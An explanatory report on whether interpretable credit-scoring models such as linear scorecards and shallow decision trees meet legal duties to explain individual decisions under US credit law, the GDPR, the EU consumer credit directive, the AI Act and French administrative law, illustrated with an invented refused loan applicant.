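# Why linear models and shallow decision trees may satisfy legal duties to explain individual decisions when opaque models may not

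## The models, the duties and one refused loan applicant

An individual explanation duty is a legal duty to tell a person the reasons for a particular decision about them. United States credit law contains such a duty, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act contain related ones. These laws cover decisions that software makes about loans, jobs and benefits. How easily an organisation can comply depends partly on the kind of statistical model the software uses. The explanation can be read directly from the arithmetic of some models, while others need a second method to reconstruct it after the decision.

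The example throughout is an invented applicant who earns €2,000 a month, has missed two payments in the past 24 months, uses 70% of the available credit limit and has lived at the current address for one year. The applicant asks a lender for a loan, and the lender's automated system refuses it.

### From four facts to a refusal

A linear model multiplies each fact by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender starts everyone at 50 points. It adds 10 points for each €1,000 of monthly income and 5 for each year at the address. It subtracts 15 points for each missed payment and half a point for each percentage point of the credit limit in use. The applicant's score is then

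50 + (10 × 2) + (5 × 1) − (15 × 2) − (0.5 × 70) = 10.

The lender approves at 30 points or more, so the applicant falls 20 points short.

A logistic model starts with the same kind of sum, using its own coefficients, and converts it into a probability, typically that the borrower will default. If the sum is *s*, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−*s*). Although the coefficients are fixed, the same increase in the sum can change the probability by different amounts. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 1 gives about 73% and a sum of 2 gives about 88%, so the first extra unit adds about 23 percentage points and the next adds about 15. The lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above a cut-off.

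A decision tree replaces the sum with a sequence of tests. The first might be whether the applicant has missed two or more payments in 24 months. If so, the next might be whether they use more than 60% of their credit limit, and if they do, the loan is refused. The tests applied to a case, from the top of the tree to the result, form its decision path. Here the path has two tests, and neither uses income or length of residence, though those may decide cases on other branches.

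In all three, a training procedure normally sets the coefficients or picks the tests by fitting them to records of past loans. The two remaining types are normally trained on such records too, but their decisions are harder to explain.

A tree ensemble adds or averages the results of many trees, often hundreds. One tree may test missed payments first, another may test them only for people on low incomes, and a third may use a different cut-off. A person can read any one of these trees but cannot keep track of how several hundred combine to produce a refusal. A neural network mixes the applicant's facts more thoroughly. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all four facts and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the units in the next layer do the same to the first layer's outputs. After a few layers, no number in the network represents missed payments alone, and large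 networks contain millions of such numbers. Ensembles and networks of this size are called opaque models, or black boxes.

### Readable while small

An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow from inputs to result. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a model's family, such as linear or neural, does not determine whether it is interpretable. On Lipton's strictest test, a person should be able to take the inputs and the coefficients and work through every step in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a very large decision tree fails that test, and a compact neural network might do better than either.

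There is no agreed size at which a model becomes too complex for a person to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They found no objective way to compare interpretability across different types of model, so they relied on structural proxies such as the number of inputs in a linear model and the size of a tree.

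Lipton points out that a whole decision tree can grow much faster than the path any one case takes through it. This matters a good deal for duties to explain individual decisions, because a tree too big to read as a whole can still yield a short account of one refusal. In a balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints, an auditor who wants to understand the lender's entire policy has to consider all 1,024 outcomes, but the refused applicant has to follow only ten tests.

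A model must be small, and its inputs must also mean something to the reader. The scorecard above works as an explanation because "missed payments" and "share of credit limit used" are ordinary phrases. If it used "component 17 of the bureau data" instead, the arithmetic would be just as short, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) set both conditions for linear and logistic models and similar ones for trees. They also find that combining trees into an ensemble destroys every form of transparency that the single tree had.

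A coefficient can be easy to read and still mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, vaccination may raise or lower the predicted risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Likewise, the lender's 15 points for a missed payment are correct only in a model that includes the other three inputs.

Lenders have long built their models with these limits in mind. Lipton reports that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trains its credit models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes credit and insurance firms that for decades used relatively few inputs and simpler methods, which may have made their models less accurate.

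### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

Rudin's article is the best-known source for the subject's central distinction, between interpretable models and explained black boxes. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model did. An explained black box combines an opaque model that makes the decision with a second method that produces an account of it afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation.

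Rudin objects to the second arrangement partly on logical grounds. If the explaining model matched the black box everywhere, the lender could use it instead of the black box. So where a lender needs both, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right for 90% of cases, a refused applicant cannot tell whether theirs is in the other 10%. Even when the two models reach the same result, they may base it on different facts. The explaining model might refuse our applicant because of the short residence, when the network relied on the missed payments.

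This argument is strong against explanations that imitate the opaque model, but weaker against statements that someone can check on the model itself. If the lender reruns its neural network with credit use at 30% instead of 70% and the network approves the loan, then "with credit use at 30% you would have been approved" is true of that network. The statement covers only one change and does not explain the rest of the calculation, so its value depends on what the applicant is entitled to know.

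Rudin also counts any model that its owner keeps secret as a black box, however simple it is. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. Publishing a complex model does little to make it easier to follow, so "opaque" here refers only to a calculation too large or tangled to follow, not to a secret one.

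### Four things people call an explanation

A person who asks for an explanation of a refusal may want any of four answers. The invented scorecard can illustrate all of them.

| What the person wants to know | An answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| How the system works in general | The lender adds points for income and years at an address, subtracts points for missed payments and credit use, and lends at 30 points or more. |
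| Why this result came out | You scored 10. Your missed payments cost you 30 points and your credit use cost you 35. |
| What would have changed it | With credit use at 30% instead of 70%, you would have scored 30 and received the loan. |
| Why the rule is justified | Past borrowers with missed payments and high credit use defaulted more often, and the law allows lenders to take both into account. |

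A general description of a system can differ from the reasons for one result. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a model that puts half of its weight on income overall, although credit history decides a particular application. An applicant told only the overall weights would draw the wrong conclusion about that decision.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, an influential 2017 reading of the GDPR, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi build on the same separation and add a point about timing. Before a decision, a lender can normally explain only how its system works, and afterwards it can also explain the decision. They make an exception for simple or linear models, because people can in principle predict the reasons for a decision in advance if the lender fully discloses the model. Given the scorecard, our applicant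 could have worked out the 10 points before applying. The applicant could not do this by hand with a large neural network, even if the lender published every number in it.

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have changed the result, and a decision usually has more than one. A record with no missed payments would have raised the applicant's score to 40, which would also have secured the loan. Both counterfactuals are true, and neither shows which change the applicant is able to make.

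Justification is a different kind of answer from the other three. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) makes a similar distinction, but *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats the explanation as one part of the justification. Górski draws a comparison with court judgments. The parties want the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that connects them, and they do not expect an account of the judge's brain activity. On that view, a credit applicant needs the same, and a list of coefficients does not provide it.

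The lender's scorecard shows why, because one line of arithmetic gives the first three answers in the table but not the last. The coefficient shows that the lender subtracts 15 points for a missed payment, but whether it should do so depends on default rates, the quality of the data and discrimination law. Selbst and Barocas distinguish two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too many and too entangled to grasp, and nonintuitive when its rules are clear but have no sensible explanation. If a three-line scorecard deducted points for an applicant's style of shoe, the applicant could read the rule easily and still have good reason to object to it.

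Applicants often care most about the answers that have the least to do with how the model works. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) suggests that people who build a system want to know whether it works as intended, while people subject to its decisions are more likely to ask whether they were treated fairly and what to do differently next time.

### The claim and its two uncertain halves

This report examines the claim that linear models, logistic models and shallow decision trees may satisfy duties to explain individual decisions where opaque models may not. Douglas (2025) makes a stronger claim in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, arguing that the right to an explanation is feasible only when the model is interpretable, because post-hoc methods give approximations that nobody can guarantee. Selbst and Barocas write more cautiously that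 a full description of a small linear model may amount to the information the GDPR requires. They add that the model's coefficients let a lender quickly identify the principal reasons, which are the specific main grounds that US credit law requires for a refusal.

Even a linear model or shallow decision tree may not satisfy a duty to explain, because an exact calculation does not always provide the explanation that a law requires. Selbst and Barocas discuss an applicant who misses approval by a single point on a scorecard with eight factors. The lender can see every number, yet it may have no honest way to name four of the eight as the principal reasons. Górski argues that formulas and numerical weights are of no use to most consumers, so a lender that only sends the applicant its equation could have a fully interpretable model and still fail to explain the refusal.

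The case against opaque models is also uncertain because it depends on how much of the calculation the law requires the lender to show the applicant. Selbst and Barocas favour interpretable models for ease of compliance, but they consider methods that vary one input at a time well suited to finding the principal reasons behind a complex model's refusal. They expect these methods to work less well when very many inputs each contribute a little. Rudin observed in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model, and proposed a separate rule against black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. If a duty requires only a few main grounds, or one change that would have reversed the refusal, a lender with a neural network might meet it by testing each statement against the network before sending it. That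 lender would have a much harder task if it had to explain how the system got from the applicant's four facts to the refusal, whereas the lender with the scorecard could show its sum.

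## Which facts about a decision each law requires

A lender that uses a neural network may be able to meet one legal duty to explain a decision but not another, because the laws differ in how much of the calculation the lender must show. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) sorts a group of European rules into four levels, according to whether they require the main features used for a decision, all the features, the way the features combined, or the whole model. A feature is an input such as income or the number of missed payments.

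### Four levels of detail

For the applicant with two missed payments and 70% of the credit limit in use, the invented scorecard and the invented decision tree give these answers:

| Level | From the scorecard | From the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Main features | Missed payments and credit use | Missed payments and credit use |
| All features | Income, years at the address, missed payments and credit use | Missed payments and credit use, the only inputs on the path |
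| Combination | 50 + 20 + 5 − 30 − 35 = 10, which is below 30 | Two or more missed payments, then more than 60% of the limit in use, so refusal |
| Whole model | The formula, with its starting value, four coefficients and pass mark | The complete tree, including branches this applicant never reached |

A linear model's formula supplies all four levels, since anyone who has it can recompute any applicant's result. A decision path supplies every level except the whole model, because it leaves out the branches that decide other people's cases. To supply the whole model, the lender would have to hand over the rest of the tree.

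For a tree, "all features" can mean the features used for one decision or those used anywhere in the tree. The tree never tested this applicant's income, so the list for this decision has two features. A law may instead require the criteria an organisation uses in general, as a Belgian insurance law does when it requires insurers to provide their "segmentation criteria". That list would have to cover every branch. For linear models, the difficulty is the number of features. When that number is huge, Bibal and colleagues suggest Lasso, a penalty applied during training that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The lender has to decide to use it when building the model, because it cannot honestly shorten the list after an applicant has asked for it.

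Opaque models can meet some of the requirements on this scale. A neural network with four inputs has as short a list of features as the scorecard. Where a law requires the main features, Bibal and colleagues accept rankings calculated by a separate method. One such method, for random forests (models that combine many decision trees), scrambles an input and measures how much the predictions worsen on records that the trees did not see in training. In its standard form, it measures how much the model depends on that input across all cases. This suits the EU rule that online marketplaces must tell consumers the "main parameters" behind their rankings, and the relative importance of those parameters, because that rule concerns the system in general. But a refused applicant needs the features that mattered in their own case, which can differ from the overall ranking, as in Górski's example of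 the income-heavy model that refused someone over credit history. A lender with an opaque model therefore needs a method that works on one applicant at a time.

The two kinds of model differ most when a law requires the lender to explain how the features combined to produce a decision. With a scorecard or a tree, the lender can show this directly. For opaque models, Bibal and colleagues point to techniques such as LIME, which fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case. They credit these techniques only with giving "insights" into that behaviour, which is less than showing the calculation.

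At the level of the whole model, they conclude that only interpretable models can comply, because people cannot understand a neural network and because some other opaque models have no fixed set of parameters to hand over. That is right if the recipient has to understand the model, but less convincing if the recipient only has to receive it, since a company can give a regulator a copy of a network's millions of numbers and the regulator's engineers can run tests on it. Their own example is also a weaker requirement than "the whole model" suggests. EU financial markets law lets a regulator require an investment firm to describe its trading algorithms, their parameters and limits, and the controls around them. None of the duties below to explain individual decisions requires disclosure of the whole model.

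### What public bodies owe in addition

Bibal and colleagues drew the four levels from rules on private decisions. An administrative authority must also give all the factual and legal grounds for its decision, and a judge must answer the parties' arguments as well. These duties are meant to let the person understand the decision and act on it, and to let whoever hears a challenge check that the decision was lawful.

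Neither coefficients nor a decision path can supply a legal ground. Suppose a benefits office uses a small decision tree, and a claimant's path ends in a refusal after the test "household income above €1,500". The path gives the fact on which the refusal rests, but not the provision that sets the limit or why the office counted a student daughter's wages as household income. If officials wrote the tree from the statute, they can attach the right provision to every test. But if a training procedure picked the tests from old case files, some tests may have no basis in any provision, and an accurate account of the path would then reveal a defect in the decision.

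An interpretable model still helps here because it makes the factual part of the reasons exact, but the legal part has to come from elsewhere. Bibal and colleagues call explaining public decisions an open challenge for machine learning because its algorithms do not work directly with legal grounds or arguments.

### The GDPR and the word "solely"

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are spread over four articles. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention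 an explanation. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, does, but recitals do not create binding duties.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for them. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for the information.

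Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR share their wording, so Wachter and colleagues inferred in 2017 that they require the same content and that a general account of how the system works would satisfy all three. Radtke sets out the case against that inference in *Right to explanation*. The EU Court of Justice has described Article 15, unlike Articles 13 and 14, as a genuine right of access, and a request would achieve little if it produced the same abstract description again. The Court settled the point in its Dun and Bradstreet judgment of February 2025, where it interpreted Article 15 as a right to an explanation of the particular decision.

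On the four-level scale, "logic" corresponds to the combination of features, because a bare list of inputs (income, missed payments, credit use, residence) doesn't show how the lender gets from them to a refusal. The EU's data protection authorities give looser guidance, telling organisations to provide "the rationale behind or the criteria relied on in reaching the decision". Bibal and colleagues place "rationale" at the combination level and "criteria" at the level of all features, so the "or" appears to let an organisation choose the easier one. But the guidance does not bind courts, and an applicant given only a list of criteria has a good argument that it leaves out the logic. The guidance also does not require organisations to disclose the full algorithm, so the whole model is more than the GDPR requires.

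These duties apply only to "solely" automated decisions, a limit that long let lenders avoid them. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by the Austrian social affairs ministry, describes how lawyers understood this limit. A decision still counted as solely automated if the human involved lacked the training or authority to depart from the system's proposal. But many lawyers thought that Article 22 no longer applied if a human reviewed the individual case, even if the reviewer in practice deferred to the system.

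The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 narrowed that loophole. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will meet payment obligations and supplies the figure to lenders. After a lender refused one applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

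The Court was concerned that applicants would otherwise have nobody to ask, because the agency could reply that it had decided nothing, and the lender would usually not know how the agency had calculated the score. So if our applicant's lender had bought the score of 10 from an agency and refused the loan because of it, the agency would have to explain the score. But if a loan officer regularly lent to people with low scores after looking at their bank statements, the lender would not be drawing strongly on the score, and Article 22 would probably not cover the score.

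The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 on data law would change these rules. It would recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful, and make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. It would also let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal would not change the phrase "the logic involved" in Article 15, so the required level of detail would stay the same. But the explanation might become harder to obtain, especially for an applicant who says they want it to sue the lender. The existing text applies unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

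### The new right for consumer borrowers

A newer and more specific duty covers consumer credit. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires a lender to assess whether a consumer can repay before it grants credit. If the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", the consumer may request human intervention, which includes a right to "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment of creditworthiness". The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer may also give the lender their own view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision.

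The directive's duty to explain applies much more widely than the GDPR's, because its wording is "involves" rather than "solely". A lender whose staff read every application must still give the explanation if software calculated a score, regardless of how strongly anyone relied on that score, which was the question in SCHUFA. Since the directive makes the explanation part of human intervention, a lender probably also needs someone who can discuss the result with the applicant, and an automatic letter may not be enough.

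The content the directive requires reaches the combination level, since it includes the "logic" and the effects on the decision. The scorecard's sum covers both. Article 18 also requires an explanation of the "risks" but does not define them. They might include the chance that the score is wrong for someone with a short credit history. A lender can learn that chance only by testing the model on past borrowers, because coefficients and decision paths do not contain it.

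Article 18 requires less of the notice of refusal. The lender must tell the consumer about the rejection without delay and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. If the lender used automated processing, it must say so and describe the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. The notice does not have to contain reasons, so a consumer who wants them has to ask.

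Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023) noted when the directive appeared. Those national rules matter because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private lender, and the countries have not moved in step:

- **Germany** ran late. Freshfields' *Germany finalises its CCD 2023 implementation* (2026) expected formal adoption by mid-May 2026, about half a year after the deadline, with the application date unchanged.
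- **Belgium** set 20 November 2026 as the date for its act, with some exceptions, as the law firm CMS reports in *New European rules on consumer credit transposed into Belgian law*.
- **Italy** may be later for some lenders. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, they must comply by 20 November 2026 or within 90 days of the Bank of Italy's implementing rules, whichever is later, again with some exceptions.

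An applicant refused credit in December 2026 should therefore check the national law first. The credit must also fall within the directive, which does not cover consumer loans above €100,000 or mortgages.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in reaching a decision and of the decision's "main elements" (current wording from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations. The European Parliament inserted the article late in the negotiations, and Wendehorst and Dorffner describe it as the only individual right in the strict sense that the act contains.

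The right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act, except systems for critical infrastructure. The list includes software that screens job applicants, assesses entitlement to public benefits, scores creditworthiness (but not software that detects fraud) or prices life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

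"Main elements of the decision" corresponds most closely to the main features. The lender could tell our applicant that missed payments and high credit use were the main elements, and the article does not expressly require the sum. A court might ask for more, since under recital 171 of the act the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The role of the system lies outside the four levels, and even a perfectly readable model contains no information about it. The lender has to say whether the score decided the case alone, set a limit within which an officer could choose, or served as one item in a file.

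Scholars disagree about how far Article 86 reaches beyond the GDPR. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and Radtke thinks it adds little to the GDPR. On that view, the two laws cover almost the same decisions, and Article 86 matters mainly for explaining the system's role, for instance where several AI systems interact. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for a separate right. But they argue that lawmakers must have meant Article 86 to add something, and that "on the basis of" covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the result. Their reading fits the text better, because a loan officer who sees a score and then makes a real decision may well be deciding on the basis of the score, even though the decision is not solely automated. The new consumer credit directive now covers many such lending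 decisions, so Article 86 could matter most for jobs and benefits.

The act exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, most commentators think this exemption also removes the duty under Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept this view when the provider has properly classified the system as exempt, but they argue that a deployer of a high-risk system cannot avoid the duty by claiming that it used the system only in a minor way.

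Some simple models may also fall outside Article 86 because the act does not count them as AI systems. Its definition excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so a scorecard whose points a credit committee chose by hand is probably excluded. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude some established uses of linear and logistic regression.

### When Article 86 takes effect

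The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

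Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* contains no later date for Chapter IX, and the *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2026 as the starting date.

But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. In *Omnibus VII* (2025), slides presenting its proposal to member states' delegations that December, the European Commission reasoned that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Duties such as Article 86 might therefore already apply, but they would have no practical effect until then. The final regulation replaced the proposal's flexible starting date with a fixed one but postponed the same sections, so the reasoning still holds. On this reading, the right becomes usable on 2 December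 2027.

An applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies its systems through Annex III, which is not part of the postponed sections and already lists credit scoring, whatever the status of Article 6. But the article also requires the listed system to be *high-risk*. Wendehorst and Dorffner note the same requirement when they discuss exempt systems. The Commission's slides do not bind a court, but the Commission's reading is stronger than the applicant's.

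A transitional rule makes the disagreement less important for private lenders. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is already in use before the high-risk rules start, the act applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. This includes a credit-scoring system that a bank runs in December 2026. Even if Article 86 formally applies now, the bank can argue that the act does not yet apply to its system, and may never apply if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

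A committee of the Dutch parliament objected to this while the regulation was being negotiated. In a letter published in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), it warned that the delay would also postpone effective protection of fundamental rights and that the wider exemption could encourage companies to bring systems to market before the new date. The warning applies to explanations too. A lender that builds its own opaque model, first puts it into service in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may never owe an explanation under Article 86. If the model first enters service in January 2028, the lender will owe one, except where other EU law already provides the right. A lender that buys a ready-made system in 2028 may still escape the duty, because the exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model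 reached the EU market or entered service there, as the European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 of the amending regulation. The GDPR and the consumer credit rules apply in all these cases.

### French administrative decisions

French law contains the most detailed of these duties, though only public bodies owe it. Under Article L.311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, an authority must tell a person when it has used an algorithm as a basis for an individual decision. The person may then ask for the rules behind the processing and the main features of how the authority applied them. Article R.311-3-1-2, which a decree of 2017 added, lists what the authority must provide in an intelligible form:

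- the degree and manner in which the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it processed and their sources;
- its parameters and, where relevant, their weighting, applied to the person's situation;
- the operations it carried out.

The duty applies even when an algorithm only contributes to the decision. Authorities may withhold legally protected secrets, and some areas, such as national defence, are exempt.

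If a public loan fund used the invented scorecard, it could take most of its answer directly from the model. The parameters are the four inputs, and the weights are the coefficients. "Applied to the person's situation" means that the fund must give the 30 points the applicant lost for two missed payments, as well as the general rule of 15 points each. The operations are adding the points and comparing the total with the cut-off of 30. A decision tree has tests and cut-offs but no weights, so the qualification "where relevant" allows the fund to leave weights out, and the decision path covers the operations. Neither model contains the sources of its data, so the fund has to record separately that the missed payments came from, say, a central bank register.

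The French rule is therefore clearly at the combination level, and its right to the rules behind the processing comes close to requiring the whole model. For a large neural network, the literal answer would be millions of weights, which could hardly be intelligible. France's Constitutional Council has separately restricted the use of algorithms that revise their own rules.

The list does not replace the ordinary duty to give reasons. When an authority must give reasons for an unfavourable decision, Article L.211-5 of the same code requires it to do so in writing and to state the considerations of law and fact on which the decision rests. This is the extra demand Bibal and colleagues describe, so a French authority may need to produce both the calculation and the legal basis.

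### The principal-reasons rule in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that takes adverse action, such as refusing a loan, to give the applicant the specific reasons or tell them that they can request those reasons. This duty applies whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. An applicant who does not receive the reasons with that notice has 60 days to request them, and the lender must then supply them within 30 days.

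Regulation B requires the lender's statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons for its decision. The lender cannot merely write that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, no fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also allows various methods of choosing the principal reasons from a score.

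Under the commentary, however, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". In the commentary's example, the notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. For our applicant, "missed payments" and "share of credit limit used" would be enough. The lender does not have to disclose the 10 points, the pass mark of 30 or the fact that lower credit use would have secured the loan.

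This is the main-features level at its least detailed, so the amount of detail required puts an opaque model at little disadvantage. The commentary is much stricter about accuracy. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the true reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness; the commentary's example is the age of a car. A post-hoc explanation that names short residence when the network relied on missed payments therefore breaks the rule, even if it sounds sensible. A lender using a scorecard can check the factors in the sum, but a lender using a neural network must first establish that the explanation method found the right ones.

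Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score from an agency must also give the applicant the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. According to the commentary on Regulation B, this disclosure does not replace the lender's own statement of reasons. The agency's factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused for a reason that does not affect the score, such as low income.

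### The duties side by side

The table shows where each duty falls on the four-level scale, based on its wording. The last column lists anything else the law requires that no model contains.

| Duty | Trigger | Content owed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects; owed when the organisation collects or obtains the data | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and envisaged consequences | Combination, in general terms |
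| GDPR, Article 15 | The same kind of decision, including a score on which a lender draws strongly; owed on request | The same information, about the particular decision | Combination |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same kind of decision, based on contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to state a view and to contest the decision | None of its own |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing; owed on request, through national law, from 20 November 2026 | Clear and comprehensible explanation, including logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | Combination, plus risks |
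| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(9) | Rejected credit application; same starting date | Notice of the rejection, of any automated processing and of the right to human assessment | Below main features |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a high-risk Annex III system; owed on request, in practice from 2 December 2027 at the earliest | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Main features, plus the system's role |
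| French code, Article R.311-3-1-2 | Individual administrative decision based on an algorithm; owed on request | Algorithm's contribution, data and sources, parameters and any weights applied to the person, operations | Combination, plus data sources and the algorithm's role; legal grounds under a separate duty |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Adverse action on a credit application, automated or not | Specific principal reasons, without how or why they counted | Main features |

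## What the EU Court of Justice counts as an adequate explanation

The GDPR does not define the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15 requires. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice's judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which arose from a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency appealed, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

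The agency had sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the score showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal impossible to understand. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had breached Article 15, or had at least failed to justify withholding the information. That decision became final, yet the agency sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, concluded that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged the city before the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to determine what information the agency had to give her.

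"Equal weighting" describes about the simplest model there is, but in CK's case it apparently did not describe the calculation behind the refusal. An explanation can therefore be easy to understand and still be wrong. This can happen with a scorecard as well as with a neural network, for instance if a lender sends out last year's points table by mistake.

### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who proposed four items as the minimum disclosure. The invented scorecard contains all of them:

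| Item on the expert's list | The same item in the scorecard |
|---|---|
| The personal data used for each factor | €2,000 monthly income, one year at the address, two missed payments, 70% of the credit limit in use |
| The mathematical formula | 50 points, plus 10 per €1,000 of income and 5 per year at the address, minus 15 per missed payment and 0.5 per percentage point of credit use |
| The value given to the person for each factor | +20, +5, −30 and −35 |
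| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | The bands in the points table, if the lender uses bands |

In the scorecard, every percentage point of credit use changes the score, so there are no intervals to disclose. Suppose instead that the lender deducted 35 points from everyone who uses between 61% and 80% of their limit. An applicant told this interval would know that correcting a recorded 70% to 65% could not change the score, but that correcting it to 60% might.

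A company using a neural network could disclose the data and, in principle, the formula. The network has no fixed values or intervals for each factor, because the effect of two missed payments, for example, depends on the other inputs. A separate method can estimate how much each factor contributed, but the network doesn't use that estimate in its calculation.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. No scorecard contains such a list. Our applicant can check that the points add up to 10, which shows that the lender's arithmetic is consistent but doesn't prove that the lender used this scorecard to make the decision.

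### The Court's test

The Court of Justice neither adopted nor rejected the expert's list. It began with the wording of Article 15, which varies between languages. The English version uses "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese use words for "useful", the Romanian uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish emphasise importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be relevant and important as well as easy to understand. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles", and the Court based its test on those two terms.

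The Court requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used a person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right to an explanation, which is to let people contest an automated decision or give their view of it. They cannot properly do either unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

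An explanation can fail this test because of its content or its form. The problem with the explanation CK received was its content. The Court left the Vienna court to establish whether the agency's actual profiling had produced a different result from the one the agency had disclosed. If so, the agency must explain the difference and how it arrived at the actual result.

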